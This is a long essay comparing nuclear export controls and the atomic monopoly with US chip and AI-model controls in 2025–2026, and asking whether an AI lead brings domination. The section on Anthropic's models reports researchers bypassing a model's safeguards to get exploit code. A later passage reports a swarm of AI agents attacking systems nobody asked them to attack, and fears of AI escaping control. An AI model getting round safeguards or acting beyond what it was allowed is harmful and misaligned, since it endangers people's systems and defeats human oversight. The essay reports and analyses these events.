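Member states and their companies did not always follow the export limits set by CoCom, which closed in 1994. Britain dropped the extra limits on trade with China in 1957, against American wishes. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers.

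The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water from the United States, and India had promised both countries to use them peacefully. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London the next year. They agreed to export listed items only under international inspection and to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. American pressure ended French sales of plutonium plants to South Korea in 1976 and to Pakistan in 1978. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme in 1991, the group also began to control civilian goods that a bomb-maker could use.

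Pakistan got around nuclear export restrictions by buying parts instead of whole plants. A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the enrichment company Urenco, went home in 1975 with Urenco's centrifuge designs and the names of its suppliers. Pakistani buyers then ordered special steel, vacuum valves and electrical equipment from European firms. Many of these items were not on any control list, or had an innocent use that the buyer could declare.

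Khan later used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology. To supply Libya, his network had a workshop in Malaysia make centrifuge parts and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where inspectors found thousands of the parts. When Libya gave up its programme that December, it handed over a bomb design that had arrived in an Islamabad tailor's bags.

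Even in the worst known failure of the nuclear controls, Pakistan took about ten years to go from stolen designs to enough uranium for a bomb. Libya had money and a complete shopping list but never produced enough. The controls couldn't stop a determined buyer, but they slowed the work and gave intelligence services more time to notice it.

### American chip rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most US export controls. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines, as it explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It has revised the rules repeatedly since.

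| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for chipmaking machines | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits |
| October 2023 | New limits that caught those two chips | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory and more chipmaking machines | China banned exports of three minerals to the United States |
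| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion |
| August 2025 | H20 sales resumed, with 15% of revenue for the US government | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Beijing threatened countermeasures |

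The first rule had a serious gap. A chip needed a licence only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the resulting chip as the H800. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1, which Americans compared to Sputnik, on 2,048 H800s that Nvidia had sold to China legally. The H20, which followed, does only about 15% as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 but has faster memory, which makes it poor for training models but rather good for running them.

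The 2023 revision also applied to Chinese companies' foreign branches. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) reminded exporters that since 17 November 2023 they had needed a licence to sell these items to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was.

By then Washington was also loosening its policy. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in exchange for what the law firm Pillsbury describes as a 25% fee for the US government. The H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay chips for American customers, and it can ship China no more than half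 of what it ships to those customers. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The US government eventually cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

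Beijing then withheld permission for large-scale imports of the chips, leaving around 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

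The nuclear record has no close parallel to this, since no supplier has offered a rival bomb-grade uranium for a quarter of the price and been refused. Klyman and Piliero's comparison of advanced chips to fissile material holds for scarcity, but neither government has treated the H200 as though it were plutonium.

### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent one in another country. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of data. They used the data to train models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips, then flew home with the results. This was apparently legal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues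 Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely ended that freedom. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply a lot of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. One that already had them must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. Officials decide each application on its merits. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

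The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H200s. The bureau counts linked data centres together, so companies can't avoid the limit by spreading chips across them. Small, unlinked sites could still serve Chinese customers. They would be little use for training a frontier model, which needs many chips working closely together, but they might be enough to run one.

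The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The commerce secretary can add more countries and may punish those that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

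Reports give different dates for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November, and the text went on public display on 16 November. The rule took effect only on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register.

Malaysia, where the Khan network once had its workshop, has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021. Its government has told the data centres to comply with the US rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the US restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted,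 according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

### China's controls on minerals

China can carry out such threats because it too controls a chokepoint, refining about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and aircraft. A single F-35 fighter jet contains more than 400 kilograms of rare earths.

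In 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced new chip rules, China banned exports of both, along with antimony, to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. A magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car factory for about a week that May.

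At the end of September 2025, the United States extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but at the end of October he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. The United States suspended its rule on affiliates from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its October controls for a year. The United States issued the rule on rented chips one week after the suspension of its affiliates rule was due to end.

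The Soviet Union never had comparable leverage over the West. Britain had modest leverage over the United States through its share of the Congo's uranium. In January 1948 it gave up much of that ore and its wartime right to veto the use of the bomb in return for a limited exchange of technical information. Washington and Beijing are bargaining as rivals rather than allies, and both now trade rules they justify by national security for concessions on tariffs and magnets. Nuclear suppliers have also made exceptions to their rules for political reasons, most notably for India in 2008, but annual negotiations over their controls have been rare.

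### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The United States has used export controls on AI models themselves once so far. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend software, through Project Glasswing.

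On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to two of its AI models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the letter unprecedented. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, the company shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic said at the time that the government had given no details of the security concern behind the order, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

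Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the ban to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had used the model to find several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the report down, but if its tests were right, the government had barred Britons and Canadians from a model because of something a Chinese model could already do.

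On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to let the government test powerful new models before release. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

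The allies' position remained unclear. The order had treated them the same as China, and the first relaxation covered only American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that nobody needed a licence to export either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign partners. Each additional user increases the risk of theft or carelessness. Withholding access from allies also carries risk, because European banks and hospitals run much the same software as American ones, so a weakness that an allied defender fails to fix may be open to attack in the United States too.

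Britain's exclusion in 1946 was similar. In both cases, the United States shut out its allies along with its rivals soon after a security scare. It also shut out foreigners who had helped build the technology it was protecting, British physicists from Los Alamos in the nuclear case and Anthropic's foreign engineers in the AI case.

But Britain waited twelve years for Congress to change the law, while the Commerce Department withdrew its letter after 18 days. British scientists also left Los Alamos knowing much of what they needed to build a bomb. A company that uses Fable 5 over the internet learns nothing about how to build it and can't use it once access stops. But the company can switch to another model the same day, whereas Britain had no other supplier of atomic bombs in 1946. American firms also lost no customers under the 1946 Act, because there was no market in nuclear weapons. Anthropic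 lost the use of a product it had begun selling three days earlier, which gave both sides a reason to settle quickly.

The lasting effect of export restrictions may be to push other governments to develop their own technology. Being cut off, even by a friendly supplier, persuaded British ministers that they needed their own bomb. An ally that lost access to a frontier model on a Friday evening might reasonably want one that no foreign official can turn off, and it could start with an open-weight model instead of spending six years on research, as Britain did.

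### Why software fits these laws badly

Export restrictions are harder to enforce on AI models than on centrifuge parts, because customs officers can inspect a crate, but a model's weights can be sent abroad over the internet without anybody seeing them. Justin Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

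The best-known example is encryption, which the United States classed as a munition until the 1990s. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. MIT Press printed the source code as a book, because books were exempt from the controls, and volunteers in Europe scanned it and rebuilt the program. The government lifted most of the restrictions by 2000.

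Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains why export control categories fit AI poorly. Control lists describe goods by technical features, such as the strength of a steel. They usually cover software only if it was specially designed for a controlled item, and technical information only if the item requires it. An algorithm that can train a chatbot, a medical scanner or a missile seeker meets neither test. The lists also generally exempt anything in the public domain, so a company that publishes an AI model's weights may escape rules that would apply if it emailed them to one customer. A broader rule could cover these cases, but Brockmann thinks it would seriously disrupt ordinary trade and research.

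Nuclear law made information secret as soon as it was created. That was possible because a few government laboratories produced nearly all of it. AI researchers have published most of their basic methods for decades, and no law can now make those methods secret.

Access over the internet is even harder to classify. The June letter covered "deemed exports". Under this old legal idea, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a person who types questions into Fable 5 never receives its weights. As Wiley's lawyers note, the bureau had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it. The June letter is hard to reconcile with that position.

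The government has since removed the only category it had written for model weights. The Biden administration created the category in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which was never enforced, and the November 2026 rule abolished it along with most of the framework. The same rule tightened control over rented chips. Officials seem to have concluded that they can control hardware more effectively because it has a physical location.

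### Have the chip controls worked?

Smugglers have got AI chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, most likely about 140,000. On the day Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, American prosecutors described a ring that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that even universities on an American blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips.

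Chip smugglers use false labels and middlemen, as the Khan network did, but they can hide among thousands of ordinary customers, while few people had a legitimate use for the parts Khan's network sold. Chip smugglers also have to keep smuggling, because a country needs new chips every year or two to stay near the frontier of AI, whereas it only needs to acquire centrifuges once to make a few bombs. Export controls can therefore still do some harm to a rival in AI even if some chips get through.

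China's own chips have not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three times as many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, and more of the chips come out faulty.

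Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported a year later that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

By a rough calculation, the controls may have set Chinese companies back about five or six months. Before the controls began, China and a few smaller markets accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Since 2022 China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. If Chinese companies had kept their earlier share, they might have had about twice as much. The compute behind the largest models has grown four- or fivefold a year, which means it doubles about every five or six months. This estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent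 abroad, and it assumes they would have used the extra chips for training. The result is close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI finds between Chinese and American models.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls had backfired. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but others have made the same argument, and there is a precedent. In April 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputer centres that it suspected of nuclear weapons work. Fourteen months later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet made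 a working chip.

But China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for the purpose in 2014, and the processors in that supercomputer were in development before Intel's sales stopped. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies, which used to prefer Nvidia's better chips and now had to find other suppliers.

Nuclear suppliers sold reactor fuel but refused to sell the plants that make it. A country with reliable fuel had less excuse to build an enrichment plant, and one that wanted a plant anyway had to build it alone. American policy on the H200 chip followed the same reasoning. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The United States kept its controls on chipmaking machines. Beijing refused the chips, apparently because it preferred to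 protect demand for Chinese ones, even with a shortage of computing power at home.

That refusal weakens both sides' arguments. If controls alone were driving China towards self-reliance, the offer of H200s should have slowed it down. But the chips are sitting in Hong Kong, so American policy can't be the only cause of China's shortage. Chipmaking machines matter more than chips in the long run, since they determine how soon China can do without Nvidia, and the controls on them have held better. The Soviet lag in computing lasted as long as CoCom did. China has a far stronger electronics industry than the Soviet Union ever had, so its lag in chips will probably be shorter.

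### Rivals on the same side

The Soviet Union joined the nuclear suppliers' first meeting in 1975 because, like the United States, it did not want more countries to have nuclear weapons. It had helped China with its nuclear programme in the 1950s and regretted it. Moscow and Washington each had tens of thousands of warheads and neither was trying to disarm the other, so they could agree about third countries while still competing with each other. China, which had once denounced the NPT as a plot by the superpowers, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The group now has 48 members, and a country that wants an enrichment plant has few places left to buy one.

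Unlike the nuclear restrictions, American AI controls target the country most able to replace what they withhold, China, which has answered with controls on minerals. CoCom is a much closer precedent, although its members decided together, whereas Washington has usually acted first and pressed others to follow. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their chipmaking machines in 2023 after the United States persuaded them to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American authority over machines made abroad. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is little help because it works by consensus and Russia is a member.

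An AI equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would need to restrict something that both the United States and China want to keep from everyone else. Models that can break into computer networks might qualify, since criminals could use them against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. But the Soviet Union could order its own ministries to keep centrifuges at home, while China would have to stop companies such as Zhipu from giving away the models that win them customers abroad.

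## Did the bomb let its owners dominate others, and would a lead in AI?

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No country has had such a clear lead in AI. If a state could dominate others simply by owning a weapon they lacked, the United States should have managed it in those four years.

### Four years with the only bomb

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. In September 1945 he met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London to discuss peace treaties with Romania and Bulgaria, where Soviet-backed Communists dominated the governments. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing. In December Byrnes agreed to accept both governments if each took in two opposition politicians. Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary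 of war, had warned Truman that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust.

The bomb did not help the United States prevent Communist gains in Eastern Europe and China, though American officials objected to nearly all of them. By the end of 1948 Communists ruled Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and in China they were winning a civil war against a government that the United States had armed.

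The monopoly may have brought some smaller gains. In August 1945 Stalin asked to occupy the northern half of Hokkaido, one of Japan's main islands. Truman refused, and Stalin cancelled the landing. In the spring of 1946 Soviet troops left northern Iran, after staying past an agreed deadline. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have never found it. The Iranian government had promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, which may also explain the withdrawal.

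Berlin is the hardest case to judge. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western part of the city, which American, British and French troops occupied. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain, the same type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but none of them was equipped to carry an atomic bomb. The Western allies flew in about 2.3 million tons of goods, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. The American monopoly on the bomb had not stopped him from starting the blockade, though it may have kept him from shooting down the transport planes.

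The American atomic threat was weaker than outsiders supposed. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. At the start of 1948 it had only about thirty aircraft that could drop them. It had also cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million, so the Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

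Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again. He told advisers during the blockade that it was not "a military weapon", because it wiped out women and children.

A bigger arsenal did not let the United States control events in Eastern Europe. In 1956 it had more than 3,000 warheads and the Soviet Union had about 400, but Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary and President Eisenhower did not intervene.

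### Do nuclear threats work?

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, persuading a rival not to do something, from compellence, making it change course or give something up. Dominating other states requires compellence.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They argue that a threat works best if the state making it can seize what it wants and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. A nuclear weapon can destroy a disputed province but can't occupy it, and a state that used one over a minor dispute would suffer serious consequences.

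Their evidence is a list of 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which one state made a military threat to change another's behaviour. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, reports that states with nuclear weapons succeeded ten times, or 20% of the time, while states without them succeeded 32% of the time. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16% of the time. In one of the failures, the United States demanded in 1964 that North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgents in the South.

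Kroenig (2013) reached a more favourable result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same journal issue. He examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and recorded each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, for a total of 52 entries. In his theory, both sides in a crisis run a growing risk of nuclear war until one backs down. The side with more warheads would suffer less in such a war, so it is willing to run a higher risk.

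| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 military threats, 1918–2001 | 52 entries from 20 crises, 1945–2001 |
| Comparison | States with and without nuclear weapons | Nuclear states with more and fewer warheads than their opponent |
| Success | The target gave in to a demand | The state achieved its basic goals |
| Result | 20% with nuclear weapons, 32% without | 54% with more warheads, 15% with fewer |

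Both results could be right, because the two studies measure different things. A state can achieve its basic goals in a crisis by keeping what it already had, which is closer to deterrence. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig pointed out that the studies used different causes and outcomes. But he said his result held when he included states without nuclear weapons, so some disagreement remains.

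Sechser and Fuhrmann's data also include only about 50 threats by nuclear states, so reclassifying the outcome of one changes the success rate by about two percentage points. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* asked how the researchers had decided which state was the challenger, and gave the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba and Kennedy demanded their removal.

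Kroenig's result has drawn heavier criticism. His later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* estimates that the superior state is over ten times more likely to achieve its goals. The raw success rates differ by a factor of less than four, so much of the effect presumably comes from his statistical model. Higgins et al. reran the analysis in *Survivability Not Superiority* with other reasonable models and ways of classifying the crises, and the link between superiority and success did not hold up. They found more support for the idea that the ability to strike back after an attack is what helps.

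Success rates can also mislead because states choose their demands. In a hypothetical example from another post on Duck of Minerva, a strong state demands 90% of whatever is in dispute and a weak one demands 30%. If each gets its way half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains three times as much.

Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have neglected this kind of selection. A state that can see it is outgunned usually avoids the crisis, so the crises that do occur are between well-matched opponents, whose arsenals don't predict the winner. If the threat comes as a surprise, the target has no chance to avoid the crisis, and a large nuclear advantage should help the state making the threat. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

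None of these studies shows that owning the bomb let a state dominate others. Kroenig's evidence concerns only an edge in a few crises between nuclear powers. Surprise could matter more for AI, because a government may not know how good its rival's AI is until a crisis has started.

### From a research lead to a decisive lead

People who think a lead in AI would let a state dominate others, though the bomb did not, usually begin with AI's effect on AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. In their argument, the leader's better models help it build still better ones, so its lead grows. It then uses that lead to develop superior hacking, intelligence gathering and weapons, until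 it can force rivals to obey.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants AI companies in democratic countries to slow down, but by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. He argues that if those projects got ahead, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage. Amodei was agreeing with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

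Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, says that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in the nuclear arms race, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. But he says a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because the leader's technology keeps improving faster than the follower's can. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes him to argue against slowing down. Anduril sells autonomous weapons, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Brose and Amodei have different interests, but they agree about how much a lead matters.

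A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI speeds up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal rate. At that pace, the average American lead over China, which Epoch AI puts at seven months, would equal nearly six years of progress at the normal rate. The American armed forces might then have technology that would once have taken years to develop. By comparison, the United States had the bomb to itself for only about four years.

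This depends on AI research speeding up that much. AI can suggest and write up experiments very quickly, but a laboratory still needs chips to run them, and making more chips requires new factories. The follower also has AI to speed up its research, even if it is weaker than the leader's. The follower can also copy the leader, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. So far, distillation and open-weight models have also made advantages short-lived.

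China also has far less compute than the United States. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should avoid squandering it. Critics think such papers exaggerate the danger from China. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs about China like religious dogma. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who fear a Chinese victory misread Beijing's capabilities. If a research lead depends mostly on compute, China is less likely than the United States to gain a runaway lead.

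### Factories, hackers and spies

Bauschard argues that military superiority takes more than a good model, because somebody still has to design the drones, find the minerals, make the parts, train the units and get everything to the battlefield. He also asks what a country would have to lead in, since the United States could have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories.

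China makes about 30% of the world's manufactured goods, nearly twice the American share, and its companies dominate the market for small drones. The need for factories is therefore a strong objection to the idea that an American lead in AI models would bring military domination. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead, because China already has the factories, though it lacks the compute that might give it that lead.

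James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds an organisational problem that more factories wouldn't solve. Even if AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly, thousands of people in companies, ministries and army units would still have to change their daily work, and many would disagree or withhold information. AI can help them plan, but it can't settle whose budget to cut. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit may go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that doing so depends more on its government and society than on its AI models.

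The United States had the science for atomic weapons in 1945, but it needed years to build the bombs and aircraft and train the crews. By then the Soviet Union had a bomb too, which ended the American monopoly. A lead of some months in AI models could likewise disappear before the models were used on the battlefield.

Hacking avoids most of these delays because it doesn't need factories or new army units. Fearon takes seriously the possibility that a state would fight much better, at least for a while, if its AI could find every intruder in its own systems and disable its rival's communications. If both sides had such AI, neither could trust its own equipment, and he thinks that might make both more hesitant to attack.

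A lead in hacking is also hard to use for threats. Unlike a bomb, which works just as well after a rival has seen it, a weakness in a rival's power grid can be fixed once the rival knows about it. A state that wants to compel a rival therefore has to either prove that it can cause harm, without revealing how, or actually cause some.

Better AI would also help a state's intelligence services, but some things are impossible to predict with any computer. Fearon points out that if a general picks an attack route by tossing a coin in private, AI can't reveal the route before he gives the order.

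The leader would also have to control its own AI. Bauschard points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, but when discussing China assumes it will obey the state that built it. In the same essay, Amodei describes what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a superintelligence escaped control, it might dominate instead of the state that had won the race.

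### Could a nuclear-armed state refuse?

Even a state with much better AI, factories and armed forces would face any nuclear weapons its rival had. Fearon uses North Korea to show how well such weapons protect a weak state. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack. Now the United States can't safely invade it, and having far more warheads hasn't helped Washington make the Kim family give up theirs.

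Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. When both sides have nuclear weapons, conflicts become more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. AI could make one side much stronger without making it care more about Taiwan.

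To escape this, a state would need AI that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop them all from reaching their targets. Fearon lists ways the rival could prevent both. If it feared that AI would make submarines easy to find in the oceans, it could put its missile submarines in lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy ships can't follow. If it faced a perfect missile defence, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country along drug-smuggling routes. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

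These countermeasures take time and could be dangerous, since a world with nuclear bombs hidden in foreign cities would hardly be stable. Fearon's argument is also little reassurance to most countries, because only nine have nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, and says that using drones early helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. However, Azerbaijan's drones mostly had human pilots. A country such as Indonesia or Brazil couldn't answer an AI-equipped attacker with a nuclear threat, so if AI allows a few states to dominate others, the dominated states will most likely be those without the bomb.

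A state can have armed superiority over such a country and still be unable to rule it. The United States flew armed drones over Afghanistan for almost twenty years against an enemy with no air force, yet the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, a situation known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). A Lowy Institute article argues that MAD's logic "dissolves" if the first state to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, because each side will rush to deploy first.

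In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a more hopeful conclusion. They proposed a counterpart to MAD called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance is sabotaged by its rivals before it succeeds. The rivals might first spy on the project, then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centres or power stations, first by hacking and finally with missiles. Since every state would expect this, none would gain by making the bid.

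Hendrycks and his co-authors think the superpowers are already in roughly this situation, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection so that nobody attacks on a false alarm.

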